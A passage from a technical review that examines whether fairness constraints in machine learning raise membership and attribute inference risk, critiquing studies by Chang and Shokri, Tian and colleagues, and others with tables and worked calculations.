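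where τ₁ is the expected frequency of a type that has appeared exactly once. In one of his examples, there are 50,000 records and 50,000 types, and the second most common type is half as frequent as the first, the third is a third as frequent, and so on. About 17% of the records are then the only one of their type. With ten equally common labels, an algorithm that does not fit these records has an error rate about seven percentage points above the lowest achievable.

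Limiting memorization can also raise error rates more for some groups than for others. Feldman considers two groups with 5,000 types each, one with 50,000 training records and the other with 10,000. Capping the memorization of every record at 0.5 raises the error rate by about 1.5 percentage points in the larger group and 3.5 in the smaller one. The increase for the larger group roughly doubles, to 3.1 points, if its 50,000 records cover 25,000 types instead of 5,000. Li, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail*, likewise distinguish between small classes, unusual but valid records, and noise. A small demographic group may contain fewer unusual people than a large one.

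Feldman's theory is about minimizing average error and includes no fairness constraint, so it does not show that such constraints increase memorization. An algorithm that is optimal in his model already memorizes the one-off records in every group, so adding a constraint would not make it memorize more. Each memorized record also helps the algorithm classify future cases of the same type, whereas memorizing six borrowers to pass a fairness check might not help anyone else.

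### Evidence from image classifiers

Two studies from 2025 looked for memorized minority examples inside neural networks. Both used ordinary training without a fairness constraint, so their results are a baseline for the effect of adding one.

In *Uncovering Memorization Effect in the Presence of Spurious Correlations*, You, Dai and colleagues (2025) trained a network on Waterbirds, a set of bird pictures pasted onto land or water backgrounds. Most waterbirds appear on water and most landbirds on land, so a network can do well on average by using the background. They then set a few of the network's channels (groups of neurons that detect the same feature across an image) to zero and measured how accuracy changed. The table gives their results for the three channels with the largest weights.

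| Group | Accuracy on training images | Accuracy on new images | Change on training images, in points | Change on new images, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landbirds on land | 97.3% | 97.0% | 0.9 | 1.8 |
| Landbirds on water (minority) | 47.8% | 35.7% | 1.6 | 2.2 |
| Waterbirds on land (minority) | 69.6% | 57.0% | 10.7 | 0.3 |
| Waterbirds on water | 97.6% | 96.3% | 0.3 | 0.2 |

For waterbirds on land, removing the three channels changed accuracy a great deal on training images but hardly at all on new ones, which is consistent with the channels storing particular examples. For landbirds on water, You and colleagues saw this pattern when they removed one channel (a change of 4.9 points on training images and 0.9 on new ones) but not when they removed three. When they set one to three channels to zero, the largest change in training accuracy was 11.96 points for a minority group and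 2.15 for a majority group. With five or ten channels, the largest changes were 20.72 and 4.06 points, respectively.

The first two columns are arguably better evidence, because the difference between them approximates average memorization. This difference is about 0.12 to 0.13 in the minority groups and about 0.01 or less in the majority groups.

In *FairDropout*, Nanfack and Belilovsky (2025) studied a network trained on CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs, to predict whether someone is blond. Only about 1% of the training images show blond men. For 100 of those images and 100 from other groups, they removed neurons one at a time until the prediction flipped, choosing neurons whose removal had little effect on other images. The images of blond men took considerably fewer removals to flip. This suggests memorization, but a prediction that was already close to the decision boundary would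 also flip easily.

In their next, more informative test, they removed the neurons they had identified for each blond man and measured accuracy on new images from the worst-performing group. Accuracy improved in about 75% of cases. They then built a training method, FairDropout, that reserves some neurons for individual examples and switches them off when the model is in use. Switching them off raised the worst group's accuracy from about 45% to about 80%.

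You et al. also improved accuracy for the worst group, from 64.0% to 80.9% on Waterbirds, by training the network to depend less on a small set of channels. In these datasets, less memorization went together with better performance for minorities. This is consistent with Feldman's theory, which concerns records whose labels can't be predicted from the rest of the data. A blond man's hair looks much like a blond woman's, so the network can learn a general rule from blond women, who are the majority, and apply it to him.

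### Models that are too simple or already fit everything

A constraint can increase memorization only if the model has the capacity to memorize more. A shallow decision tree cannot give each of the lender's six women her own leaf. If no general rule picks them out either, the tree can close the gap only by treating other people differently, for example by refusing more men. Whether a model is too simple to memorize also depends on the features. Even a logistic regression can rely heavily on a handful of records if they are the only ones with a certain feature, like the children in Koh and Liang's hospital data.

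At the other extreme, a model may already classify every training record correctly. Its training error is then zero in every subgroup, so its equalized odds gap on the training data is also zero. In the reductions method, this means there is no violation in the first round, the paired multipliers continue to cancel out, and every later round repeats ordinary training. The model may still be much less accurate for some groups than for others on new data.

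Veldanda, Brugere and colleagues (2022), in *Fairness via In-Processing in the Over-parameterized Regime*, observed this with MinDiff, a method in Google's TensorFlow software. MinDiff adds a penalty to the loss when the model's scores for people with a positive label differ between two groups. They trained networks of increasing width on Waterbirds and CelebA. Below the width at which a network could fit all its training data, a stronger penalty substantially reduced the gap between groups in false negative rates on new Waterbirds images. Above that width, the gap on the training data had already vanished, which they call an "illusion of fairness," so a stronger penalty had almost no effect on new images.

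The penalty worked again in large networks when Veldanda and colleagues prevented them from fitting the training data perfectly. They stopped training early, penalized large weights, or reversed the direction of training whenever the loss fell below a set level. With these measures, the large networks became fairer than the small ones.

Statistical parity is an exception, because even a perfect predictor can violate it, as in the Broward County data. The constraint then remains active and forces the model to get some training records wrong.

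Reweighting can also stop working in large models. Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM*, prove this for linear models with more parameters than training records. Each training step changes the parameters by a weighted sum of the records' feature vectors, so training can only reach parameters that differ from their starting values by such a sum. If no record's feature vector is a linear combination of the others', only one of these reachable solutions fits all the training labels. Training therefore ends at the same solution whatever the weights, although they affect the path it takes. The proof assumes a squared loss, a small learning rate and weights that settle at positive values.

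For very wide neural networks, Zhai and colleagues show that the difference between reweighting and ordinary training shrinks towards zero as the width grows. Regularization does not change this unless it is strong enough to reduce training accuracy noticeably. If reweighting leads to the same final model as ordinary training, each record also has the same influence on that model, and fairness adds no privacy risk. The result does not cover the reductions method once its multipliers grow large enough to reverse labels, because the model then fits different labels.

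Other interventions still work in large models. Maity, Roy and colleagues (2022) show in *How does overparametrization affect performance on minority groups?* that discarding majority records until the groups are the same size improves minority performance, even where reweighting may fail. In the type of regression they analyse, making the model larger alone also helps the minority.

### Where the extra cost should be largest

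These limits suggest that fairness constraints increase privacy risk most in models of intermediate flexibility. Very simple models cannot memorize much with or without a constraint. Models that already fit all their training data have done whatever memorization that fit requires, so an error-based constraint adds little risk, although their overall privacy risk may well be the highest.

This is an inference rather than a direct finding, since neither Veldanda and colleagues nor Zhai and colleagues measured membership inference. Chang and Shokri's experiment on synthetic data is consistent with it. Their unconstrained network classified only half of the smallest subgroup's training records correctly, so it could still memorize more. So could the network that You and colleagues trained on Waterbirds, which had training accuracy of 48% and 70% in its two minority groups, although Veldanda and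 colleagues had models that fit the same kind of data completely. The number of parameters is therefore a poor guide to whether a constraint will increase memorization, and checking how well the unconstrained model fits each subgroup's training records is more useful.

The inference also does not show whether the constraint will raise or lower the risk, because an intermediate model has enough capacity to learn a better general rule for a subgroup as well as to memorize its records.

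## First measurements: fair and unconstrained models compared

Chang and Shokri made the first systematic measurements of how fairness constraints increase privacy risk, in a study circulated in 2020 and published in 2021. They trained pairs of models on the same records, one with an equalized odds constraint and one without, and ran the same membership inference attack on both. Privacy risk rose most clearly for the subgroups that the unconstrained models classified worst, in one case from 0.71 to 0.82. Two features of the study's design make these figures less reliable, although neither explains the whole rise.

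### A separate threshold for each subgroup

The attack uses a different loss threshold for each subgroup, where earlier attackers applied a single threshold to everybody. Chang and Shokri reasoned that a model fits some subgroups better than others, so a loss typical of a training record in one subgroup may be typical of a new record in another. The attacker can pick the threshold for a record's subgroup because they already know its group and label.

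For each trained model, Chang and Shokri picked the threshold that best separated training-set members from non-members within a subgroup. A real attacker could not do this without knowing the training set. The two researchers defend the choice by arguing that it comes closer to the strongest possible attack.

The fair models were trained using the reductions method, mostly with a tolerance δ of 0.001. Because the method produces a mixture of models, the attacker sees a record's expected loss over the mixture.

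### Results on synthetic data

The first experiments used 2,500 artificial records with two features each. A fifth of the records belonged to a minority group, and only a tenth of those had a negative label. Half the records went into training, so a typical training set held about 25 minority negatives. Chang and Shokri placed the minority negatives in the same region as the positives, and the majority negatives well to one side. A network that learned where most negatives are would therefore misclassify many minority negatives.

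They split the data in half at random 30 times and trained a small unconstrained network and a fair mixture on the training half of each split. Each record was in the training half about 15 times. The table shows the averages for one set of runs, with the unconstrained model first and the fair one second.

| Subgroup | Training records | Accuracy in training | Accuracy on new records | Privacy risk |
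|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minority negatives | 25 | 47.8% → 81.2% | 41.6% → 53.8% | 0.607 → 0.683 |
| Minority positives | 225 | 85.8% → 86.6% | 85.1% → 83.8% | 0.529 → 0.542 |
| Majority negatives | 500 | 85.1% → 81.3% | 84.6% → 80.9% | 0.521 → 0.519 |
| Majority positives | 500 | 89.2% → 86.8% | 89.0% → 86.4% | 0.522 → 0.521 |

The fair model correctly classified about eight more of the 25 minority negatives in the training set than the unconstrained model did. Accuracy on new records rose by only a little over a third as much, so part of the gain came from learning something general about the subgroup and the rest came from memorizing its training records. This is why the constraint closed the fairness gap in training but not on new records. Memorization, measured by the change in loss, doubled to 0.58 in this subgroup and barely changed in the others.

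The same pattern holds for individual records. Among minority negatives, the records whose training accuracy improved most were also the ones the attack became better at recognizing as members. On average, privacy risk rose by 0.069 for minority negatives and fell slightly for the other three subgroups.

Chang and Shokri also looked at the 20 records with the highest risk under the fair models, most of them minority negatives. The risk of one rose from 0.63 under the unconstrained models to 0.93 under the fair ones, or from 19 to 28 correct guesses out of 30. This example probably exaggerates the effect. With only 30 guesses per record, some records will be in the top 20 partly by chance, and their risk under the unconstrained models will tend to look lower. The subgroup averages do not have this problem.

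### What raised and lowered the cost

Chang and Shokri then varied the synthetic data and the constraint. As they tightened δ, training accuracy, memorization and privacy risk all rose for the minority negatives. The constraint also added more privacy risk when they made the minority group smaller, or kept its size and gave it fewer negatives. With the proportions fixed, a larger training set reduced the risk by a similar amount for fair and unconstrained models.

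The researchers varied the initial unfairness by moving the centre of the minority negatives, which made the subgroup easier or harder to tell apart from the positives. The larger the unconstrained model's fairness gap, the more the correction reduced privacy. The people with the most to gain from a correction therefore also faced the largest increase in privacy risk.

Chang and Shokri also tested post-processing, adjusting the trained network's decisions with a method from Hardt and colleagues. This lowered the risk for minority negatives from 0.639 to 0.55, whereas the reductions method raised it to 0.688 in the same set of runs. However, the adjustment did not help the subgroup it was meant for. Training accuracy for minority negatives fell from 52.2% to 48.4%, and the method closed the gap by lowering accuracy for majority negatives from 85.6% to the same 48.4%. The model had not fitted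 anyone more closely, so the attacker had nothing new to detect. Part of the drop in risk may also come from the output, since adjusted decisions carry less detail than a network's scores.

### Bank customers, defendants and law students

For real data, Chang and Shokri used decision trees with a maximum depth of 10 and averaged the results over 20 runs. Besides the COMPAS records, they used two other datasets. One has 24,391 records from a bank's marketing campaign, and the task is to predict which customers will sign up for a deposit. The other has 16,672 records of law students, and the task is to predict who will pass the bar exam. They divided the bank's customers into groups at age 25, and the people in the other two datasets once by race (white or non-white) and once by gender.

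They call a subgroup unprivileged if the unconstrained model is less accurate for it than for people with the same label in the other group. The table gives their results for the subgroup they marked as unprivileged in each comparison. The fairness gaps are for the single tree on its training data, and the record counts are calculated from the subgroup shares.

| Dataset | Unprivileged subgroup | Training records | Fairness gap | Privacy risk | Privacy cost |
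|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank (age) | Subscribers aged 25 or over | 1,460 | 0.056 | 0.611 → 0.644 | 0.033 |
| COMPAS (race) | White defendants who reoffended | 340 | 0.128 | 0.611 → 0.648 | 0.037 |
| COMPAS (gender) | Men who did not reoffend | 860 | 0.095 | 0.569 → 0.591 | 0.022 |
| Law (race) | White students who failed | 225 | 0.267 | 0.711 → 0.818 | 0.107 |
| Law (gender) | Men who failed | 210 | 0.031 | 0.724 → 0.788 | 0.064 |

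"Unprivileged" here means the group that the model misclassifies most for a given label, and the fairness constraint focuses training on this group. It need not be the group that society disadvantages. In both comparisons by race, the exposed people are white, because the trees were worst at recognizing white defendants who reoffended and white students who failed. In Chang and Shokri's conference slides on COMPAS, white defendants who reoffended have the highest privacy risk of the four subgroups with or without the constraint.

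On the Bank data, privacy risk rose most for subscribers under 25, a subgroup not shown in the table. They make up 0.7% of the records, with about 85 in the training set, and their risk rose from 0.645 to 0.707.

The Law (race) comparison has the largest gap and the largest increase in privacy risk, as expected from the synthetic experiments. The two COMPAS comparisons also fit, since the same records have a smaller gap and a smaller increase in risk by gender than by race. Law (gender) does not fit, because the risk for men who failed rose by 0.064 even though the gap was only 0.031. Chang and Shokri think this subgroup was too small for the model to find a general pattern.

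Constraining the Law model by race also barely improved its accuracy on new white students who failed. Its accuracy for this group rose from 43.4% to 54.3% in training, but only from 10.8% to 11.8% among new students. The white students in the training data who had failed also faced a much higher privacy risk. For non-white students who failed, accuracy on new students fell from 28.6% to 23.3%. The fairness gap on new students therefore shrank from 0.178 to 0.115 mostly because the model became worse at recognizing non-white students who would fail.

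### Deeper trees and neural networks

Chang and Shokri repeated the Law (race) experiment with shallower and deeper trees. The table shows the privacy risk for the two subgroups of students who failed.

| Maximum depth | White students who failed | Cost | Non-white students who failed | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.561 → 0.583 | 0.022 | 0.585 → 0.574 | −0.011 |
| 10 | 0.711 → 0.818 | 0.107 | 0.726 → 0.745 | 0.019 |
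| 15 | 0.874 → 0.955 | 0.081 | 0.815 → 0.879 | 0.064 |

The trees of depth 5 had little capacity to memorize, and the constraint raised accuracy on new records for white students who failed only from 9.2% to 13.1%. The trees met the constraint mainly through lower accuracy on new records for non-white students who failed, which dropped from 33.4% to 13.3%. For white students, the added privacy risk was highest at depth 10, as expected if fairness constraints add most risk to models of intermediate flexibility. But the pattern could also arise because the risk measure cannot exceed 1. At depth 15 the single tree was already at 0.874, and the constraint closed about two-thirds of the remaining gap to 1, compared with just over a third at depth 10.

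Neural networks showed smaller effects on the same data. In an earlier version of the paper, Chang and Shokri report that the risk rose from 0.589 to 0.628 for white students who failed and from 0.608 to 0.625 for white defendants who reoffended. On the Bank data, the risk did not increase for any subgroup. The fair network there had found the trivial solution of predicting that almost nobody would sign up. Accuracy for new customers who did sign up fell from about 50% to about 6% in both age groups.

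### How much a hand-picked threshold adds

The design's first weakness is that Chang and Shokri chose each threshold on the same records they used to score it, which exaggerates the risk for small subgroups. A standard result about comparing two samples gives the size of this bias.

1. For a threshold t, let F₁(t) be the share of members with a loss below t and F₀(t) the same share for non-members. The attack's balanced accuracy is 0.5 + (F₁(t) − F₀(t))/2.
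2. Picking the best threshold means taking the largest value of F₁(t) − F₀(t), written D.
3. If there is no signal, members and non-members are random samples from the same distribution. With n members and m non-members, let N = nm/(n + m). For reasonably large samples, the probability that D exceeds x is then about exp(−2Nx²).
4. The mean of D is the area under that curve, ½√(π/(2N)). Half of it goes into the balanced accuracy, so

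expected balanced accuracy ≈ 0.5 + ¼√(π/(2N)).

For 500 members and 500 non-members, this is 0.52. For 25 of each, it is 0.59, or 0.58 by an exact count. Averaging over 30 runs does not remove the bias, because it has the same sign in every run. The bias is smaller when losses take only a few distinct values, because there are fewer thresholds to choose from. Kulynych and colleagues found a smaller bias in their own simulation.

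Chance could therefore account for most of the 0.607 that Chang and Shokri report for minority negatives under the unconstrained network. Their comparison with the older attack also suggests this. With one threshold for all 2,500 records, which limits the effect of chance in any one subgroup, the risk for minority negatives was 0.529. With a threshold per subgroup, it was 0.618. The difference of 0.089 is about what chance alone would produce for a subgroup of this size, though Chang and Shokri take it as evidence that their attack is stronger.

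The constraint still raised the privacy risk for minority negatives. With the single threshold, the risk rose from 0.529 to 0.608, an increase of 0.079. With separate thresholds, it rose by 0.074. If anything, the hand-picked thresholds understate the increase, because luck contributes less to the measured risk when there is a real difference to find.

Another check does without a threshold altogether. Kulynych and colleagues prove that if an attacker sees only whether a prediction is right or wrong, the best attack has an advantage equal to the difference between training accuracy and accuracy on new records. In terms of privacy risk,

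risk = 0.5 + (training accuracy − accuracy on new records)/2.

For minority negatives, the accuracies in the first table give 0.531 for the unconstrained network and 0.637 for the fair one. So the figure does rise on the synthetic data, from a lower baseline than the headline figure suggests.

On the real data, the subgroups are larger and the bias is smaller. Chance would add at most about 0.03 for the 225 white students who failed and 0.05 for the 85 young bank customers who signed up. This bias might not cancel out completely between the two models, because a mixture of trees produces more distinct losses than one tree, and so more thresholds to choose from. But even if the bias affected only the fair model, most of the 0.107 increase for the white students would remain.

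### A mixture compared with a single tree

The second weakness is harder to dismiss because the fair model differs from the unconstrained one in two ways. It satisfies a fairness constraint, and it is also a mixture of models, which can increase privacy risk by itself.

Suppose a mixture has ten trees. Six classify each training record correctly, and one classifies each new record correctly. An attacker who sees the answer of one random tree has a balanced accuracy of 0.75, by the formula above. An attacker who sees the average over all ten can tell members from non-members every time, because members score 0.6 and non-members score 0.1. The trees are equally accurate in both cases, and neither case involves a fairness constraint.

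Rezaei, Shafiq and Liu (2021), in *Accuracy-Privacy Trade-off in Deep Ensemble*, found this effect in image classifiers. They trained up to ten networks on the same images, varying only the random starting weights, and averaged the networks' confidence scores. On CIFAR-10, an attack that adjusts for the difficulty of each image identified 0.78% of the members of a single network's training set at a false positive rate of 0.1%. Against the ten-network ensemble, it identified 6.56%. More of the networks agreed on the right answer for a training image than for a new one, so the averaged confidence scores differed between the two. In some cases the attack worked better on the ensemble even though the ensemble had a smaller gap between training and test accuracy than a single network.

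The effect depends on how often the models disagree. Rezaei and colleagues found that averaging changed almost nothing on the tabular Adult and Texas hospital datasets, because the networks nearly always made the same predictions. The trees in a fair mixture are likely to disagree more often, since the reductions method reweights the records between rounds.

Several of Chang and Shokri's results look like an ensemble effect. With trees of depth 10, the risk rose in 18 of the 20 subgroups across their five comparisons, including many that the constraint was not meant to help. On Law (gender), where the single tree was already nearly fair, the risk rose by more than 0.05 for both men and women who had failed. For non-white students who had failed, the constraint lowered training accuracy from 70.1% to 54.5%, which should mean less memorization, yet their measured risk rose.

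The paper's accuracy figures seem to offer more direct evidence. On COMPAS with race as the protected attribute, the single tree classified 72.4% of its training records correctly, while the mixture with a loose tolerance of 0.1 classified 79.4%. The mixture's fairness gap was no smaller than the tree's (0.108 compared with 0.097), so greater fairness can't explain the better fit.

Mixing can't explain the seven-point lead either. Chang and Shokri score a mixture by its expected accuracy, which is the average accuracy of its trees and so can't exceed that of the best one. The 72.4% is also doubtful, because the earlier version of the paper gives 78.9% for what appears to be the same kind of tree. The Law data have a similar conflict. The later version gives the single tree's overall training accuracy as 95.9%, but its own subgroup figures average out to 97.5%, the number in the earlier version.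 The seven-point lead may therefore come from an error in the table or from a difference in how they trained the single tree.

The right-or-wrong formula separates the two effects better. It depends only on the average accuracy of the trees, so the extra information in a mixture's averaged scores does not affect it. The table compares it with the loss-threshold attack on the Law (race) data.

| Model | White students who failed: loss threshold | Right or wrong only | Non-white students who failed: loss threshold | Right or wrong only |
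|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single tree | 0.711 | 0.663 | 0.726 | 0.708 |
| Mixture, δ = 0.1 | 0.777 | 0.694 | 0.744 | 0.690 |
| Mixture, δ = 0.01 | 0.810 | 0.715 | 0.743 | 0.660 |
| Mixture, δ = 0.001 | 0.818 | 0.713 | 0.745 | 0.656 |

When the attacker sees only whether each prediction is right or wrong, the risk for white students who failed still rises, but by 0.05 instead of 0.107. For non-white students who failed, it falls by 0.05, consistent with their lower training accuracy. The constraint seems to have shifted memorization from the non-white subgroup to the white one. Averaged scores probably raised the measured risk of both subgroups, and the choice of thresholds may have added to it.

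The effect of δ supports this reading. More than half of the increase for white students, 0.066 of 0.107, came with the move from a single tree to a mixture with δ = 0.1, which combines the effects of mixing and of the constraint. The remaining 0.041 came from tightening the constraint, with mixtures being compared to mixtures. Non-white students' risk did not change over that range, so the rise for white students is hard to attribute to mixing in general. A tighter tolerance might still require a more varied mixture, in which case some of the 0.041 would also be an ensemble effect.

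In their synthetic experiments, Chang and Shokri also trained fair mixtures for equal opportunity, which comes close to a proper control for the effect of mixing networks. Equal opportunity constrains only people with a positive label, so it does not push the model to fit minority negatives. The risk for minority negatives was 0.605, almost the same as the 0.607 for the unconstrained network. When they equalized only false positive rates, which does push the model to fit this subgroup, the risk rose to 0.679, almost as high as under equalized odds. The increase in that experiment therefore came from fitting the subgroup, not from mixing networks.

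No such control exists for the decision trees, which produced the most striking figures. A suitable control would be a mixture of the same number of trees trained without a constraint, for instance with the fairness weights shuffled among the records so that the trees still differ. How much the averaged scores matter in practice also depends on the system. If a lender draws one tree at random for each decision, only someone who can submit the same application many times can learn the average. A lender that draws once per applicant and keeps the result does not reveal it.

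Later studies, including *Do Fairness Interventions Come at the Cost of Privacy* (2025), have examined the same question with other methods and attacks. Suleymanov and colleagues found that the reductions method itself lowered privacy risk for some subgroups.

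## Image classifiers before and after a fairness correction

Chang and Shokri's evidence came mostly from decision trees. Tian, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *When Fairness Meets Privacy*, made a similar comparison with neural networks that classify photographs of faces, and found that standard attacks did worse on the fair models. They also found that an outsider who sees a model's outputs both before and after the correction can learn more than from either version alone. It is unclear how much of this extra leakage comes from the fairness correction, because they did not test a pair of versions trained without one. They published the study as a conference paper in 2024 and added attribute inference in *Do Fairness Interventions Come at the Cost of Privacy*.

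### Attacks on each version

In the main experiment, the networks predicted whether people in CelebA photographs were smiling, with gender as the protected attribute. To make the networks unfair, Tian and colleagues sampled the training photographs so that one gender outnumbered the other nine to one, but kept the test photographs balanced. They did the same with two other face datasets, UTKFace and FairFace, where the task was to predict whether someone was white.

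Their main intervention was fair mixup, which trains the network on blends of photographs from different groups. On CelebA, they also tried a fairness constraint, resampling, reweighting, and adversarial training, which removes information about gender from the network's internal features.

The two attacks were a score-based attack and LiRA. The score-based attack trains shadow models, then trains a separate classifier to recognize members from the models' outputs. The table gives the accuracy of the score-based attack and LiRA's true positive rate at a false positive rate of 0.1%.

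| Dataset | Attack | Unconstrained model | Fair model | Both versions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | Score-based | 59.8% | 53.2% | 60.6% |
| CelebA | LiRA | 0.6% | 0.2% | 1.2% |
| UTKFace | Score-based | 58.5% | 52.6% | 60.2% |
| UTKFace | LiRA | 0.9% | 0.7% | 1.7% |
| FairFace | Score-based | 63.6% | 63.3% | 65.2% |
| FairFace | LiRA | 1.3% | 0.9% | 2.3% |

On CelebA, fair mixup reduced the equalized odds gap from 21.7 to 5.6 percentage points, and the privacy cost of fairness was −0.066, meaning that privacy risk fell. On FairFace, the gap shrank even more, from 22.2 to 3.9 points, but the score-based attack worked almost as well as before. A large improvement in fairness therefore doesn't guarantee a large fall in privacy risk.

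Tian and colleagues also tested networks on tabular data. The attack's accuracy fell by 0.5 to 2.2 points in two comparisons on Adult and two on COMPAS, one of the datasets on which Chang and Shokri's fair trees had become more exposed. Tian and colleagues attribute the difference to the type of model. They argue that the fairness method made the trees more confident about both majority and minority records, while their own networks were already confident and the correction made them less confident about the majority.

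### Why the fair models leaked less

A two-class classifier gives two scores that add up to one, so the score-based attack effectively has one number to use and can do little more than apply a threshold to it. Over 100 runs, Tian and colleagues found that the correction raised the loss on most training photographs, while scores on new photographs changed little. Suppose the unconstrained network is typically 97% confident about training photographs and 88% confident about new ones. A threshold of 92% separates the two groups fairly well. If the correction lowers confidence on the training photographs to 89%, no threshold separates them well.

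Some of this may be due to regularization rather than fairness, because a network that trains on blended photographs has less opportunity to fit any one of them exactly. A useful control would blend photographs at random, without regard to gender, but Tian and colleagues do not report one. Rezaei and colleagues tested a defence that combines ordinary mixup with another regularizer and found that it generally made attacks less effective. But at a false positive rate of 0.1%, their attack on a single CIFAR-10 network identified 1.90% of members with the defence and 0.78% without it.

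The other four interventions suggest that blending is not the whole explanation, since the attack also did worse on those fair models.

| Intervention on CelebA | Accuracy on new photographs | Equalized odds gap, in points | Attack on this version | Attack on both versions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.6% | 21.7 | 59.8% | |
| Fair mixup | 90.5% | 5.6 | 53.2% | 60.6% |
| Resampling | 89.9% | 6.1 | 52.3% | 61.2% |
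| Reweighting | 89.5% | 6.1 | 55.4% | 60.9% |
| Adversarial training | 85.2% | 11.3 | 54.9% | 61.9% |
| Fairness constraint | 87.8% | 12.3 | 54.7% | 64.3% |

However, Tian and colleagues took their code for these four methods from other projects. If that code trained the networks for a different length of time or with different regularization, those differences could also have affected how well the attack worked.

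### What the averages can hide

These figures are all averages over both genders, and the minority made up only a tenth of the training photographs. Suppose the attack's accuracy was 59.8% for both groups before the correction, then fell to 50.2% for the majority and rose to 80% for the minority. If the attacked photographs had the same nine-to-one mix, the average after the correction would be 53.2%, as reported. The averages are therefore consistent with a large rise in the minority's risk, though nothing suggests that it rose this much.

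The group-level evidence covers the classifier's scores but not the results of attacks. Tian and colleagues' plots show that the correction spread out the majority's scores and concentrated the minority's. *Do Fairness Interventions Come at the Cost of Privacy* contradicts itself about the direction of the change. Its introduction reports that scores rose for most of the majority's training data and fell for the minority's, while a later section reports the reverse. The later account fits better with the higher losses on most training photographs. If it is right, the network became more confident about the minority's training photographs, and an attack that treats high confidence as a sign of membership could identify them more easily.

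### Attacks on both versions

Tian and colleagues adapt the score-based attack to use each photograph's scores from both versions of the classifier. For LiRA, they replace each bell curve with a two-dimensional one, described by the mean score in each version and the covariance between the two scores. The attacker estimates one such distribution for members and another for non-members, then checks which better fits the photograph's pair of scores. This can expose a member whose score is unremarkable in both versions but changed unusually between them.

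On CelebA, an attack that uses both models is 7.4 points more accurate than an attack on the fair model alone. It is only 0.8 points more accurate than an attack on the unconstrained model alone, which reaches 59.8%. The smaller figure is the gain from adding the fair model, since anyone who has both models already has the unconstrained one. That gain is 1.7 points on UTKFace and 1.6 on FairFace.

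Adding the second version improved LiRA more, raising its true positive rate to 1.8 to 2 times its rate on the unconstrained model alone. *Estimating Model-Level Membership Inference Vulnerability Without Reference Models* (2025) links this measure to the test in European data protection law for whether someone is "reasonably likely" to be singled out.

The gains were larger in some other settings. When the score-based attack used the unconstrained and fair CelebA models together, it found 3.9% of members at a false positive rate of 0.1% if the fair model was trained with the fairness constraint, and 3.3% if it was trained with adversarial training. The attack found almost none using the unconstrained model alone. Tian and colleagues also tested a ten-class set of images in which some classes were mostly in colour and others mostly in greyscale. LiRA's accuracy on these images was 54.6% against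 the unconstrained model, 50.5% against the fair one and 65.2% against both together.

On CelebA, an attack on the training data would be 53.2% accurate if developers corrected the model before releasing it. If they released it first and corrected it later, an attacker who had saved the old scores could reach 60.6%.

### Inferring gender from two scores

Having both versions of the model helped attackers much more with attribute inference. *Do Fairness Interventions Come at the Cost of Privacy* reports attacks that try to infer a person's gender from the smile scores alone. They were right 56.5% of the time with the unconstrained model, 47.5% with the fair one and 75.2% with both. The test photographs were balanced by gender, so 47.5% is slightly worse than guessing.

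A simplified example shows how two models' scores together can reveal more than either score alone. Suppose the unconstrained model adds 0.1 to every woman's smile score and subtracts 0.1 from every man's, and the fair model removes this bias. An unconstrained score of 0.7 could belong to a woman whose unbiased score is 0.6 or to a man whose unbiased score is 0.8. The fair score alone doesn't reveal gender either. But if someone's score falls from 0.7 to 0.6, she is a woman, and if it rises to 0.8, he is a man. The fairness correction creates this signal, so retraining the same model without a correction would be unlikely to produce one as strong.

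The practical danger is smaller than one would expect from the 75.2% figure, at least for photographs, because an attacker who can submit someone's picture can usually see the person's gender in it. The attack is more useful to someone who has a log of scores without the pictures, or perhaps to someone targeting a lender whose application form does not ask for sex.

Attackers with access to the networks' internal features inferred gender correctly 83.4% of the time before the correction, 82.9% after it, and 87.6% using both versions. Fair mixup hid gender in the network's scores but hardly removed it from the features.

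### The missing control

An attacker might infer membership more accurately with access to any second version of a model, whether or not it is fairer. To separate the effect of the fairness correction from the effect of having a second model, Tian and colleagues would have needed to attack two networks trained without a fairness constraint on the same photographs, starting from different random weights.

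A simple calculation shows that the result of this test is hard to predict. Suppose an attacker's scores for members and non-members follow bell curves with a standard deviation of 1. Members score higher on average, by d₁ in the first version and d₂ in the second, and the correlation between a record's two scores is ρ within each group. An attacker who combines the versions in the best way faces an effective separation of

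D = √[(d₁² − 2ρd₁d₂ + d₂²) / (1 − ρ²)]

and has a balanced accuracy of Φ(D/2), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The CelebA accuracies of 59.8% and 53.2% correspond to separations of about 0.50 and 0.16. For the retrained pair, both separations are 0.50.

| Correlation between versions | Unconstrained and fair | Two unconstrained versions |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60.4% | 63.8% |
| 0.8 | 62.6% | 60.4% |

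If the two versions' scores are uncorrelated, each leaks separate information about a photograph, and the attacker does better with both. If they are strongly correlated, the fair version's score mainly reflects how easy the photograph is to classify, and the difference between the scores indicates how much the unconstrained model had memorized it. But a second version with stronger regularization and no fairness objective could serve the same purpose, so a full test would also need that control.

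The results for five interventions on CelebA give some reason to think that leakage depends on how much the model changes rather than on how much fairer it becomes. Tian and colleagues found that fairer versions of a model generally made the combined attack stronger, which they attribute to the larger difference in fairness between the two versions. Across interventions, however, the fairness constraint and adversarial training reduced the equalized odds gap least and leaked most in combination with the unconstrained model. Tian and colleagues suggest that these two methods sacrifice more accuracy for fairness.

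The closest existing control comes from Rezaei and colleagues, whose networks differed only in their random starting weights. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, their attack identified 0.78% of the training records of a single CIFAR-10 network and 2.42% when it was given the average of two. On CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes, the figures were 0.54% and 1.52%. Adding a second network thus roughly tripled the true positive rate without any fairness change. In Tian and colleagues' main experiments on faces, adding the fair version to the unconstrained one at most doubled LiRA's true positive rate, although the increase was larger in some other settings, such as from 0.7% to 2.4% on the ten-class images. The datasets and attacks differ too much for a direct comparison, and two-class networks may disagree less. *From Multiplicity to Vulnerability* (2026) found that models trained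 independently on one dataset leak substantially more in combination than a single network trained on several tasks.

### Leakage from model updates

Other researchers have studied what happens when developers update a model with new records. The simplest case is an average. If the mean salary of 999 employees is $50,000, and it rises to $50,070 when one person joins, an observer needs both means to work out that the newcomer earns 1,000 × $50,070 − 999 × $50,000 = $120,000.

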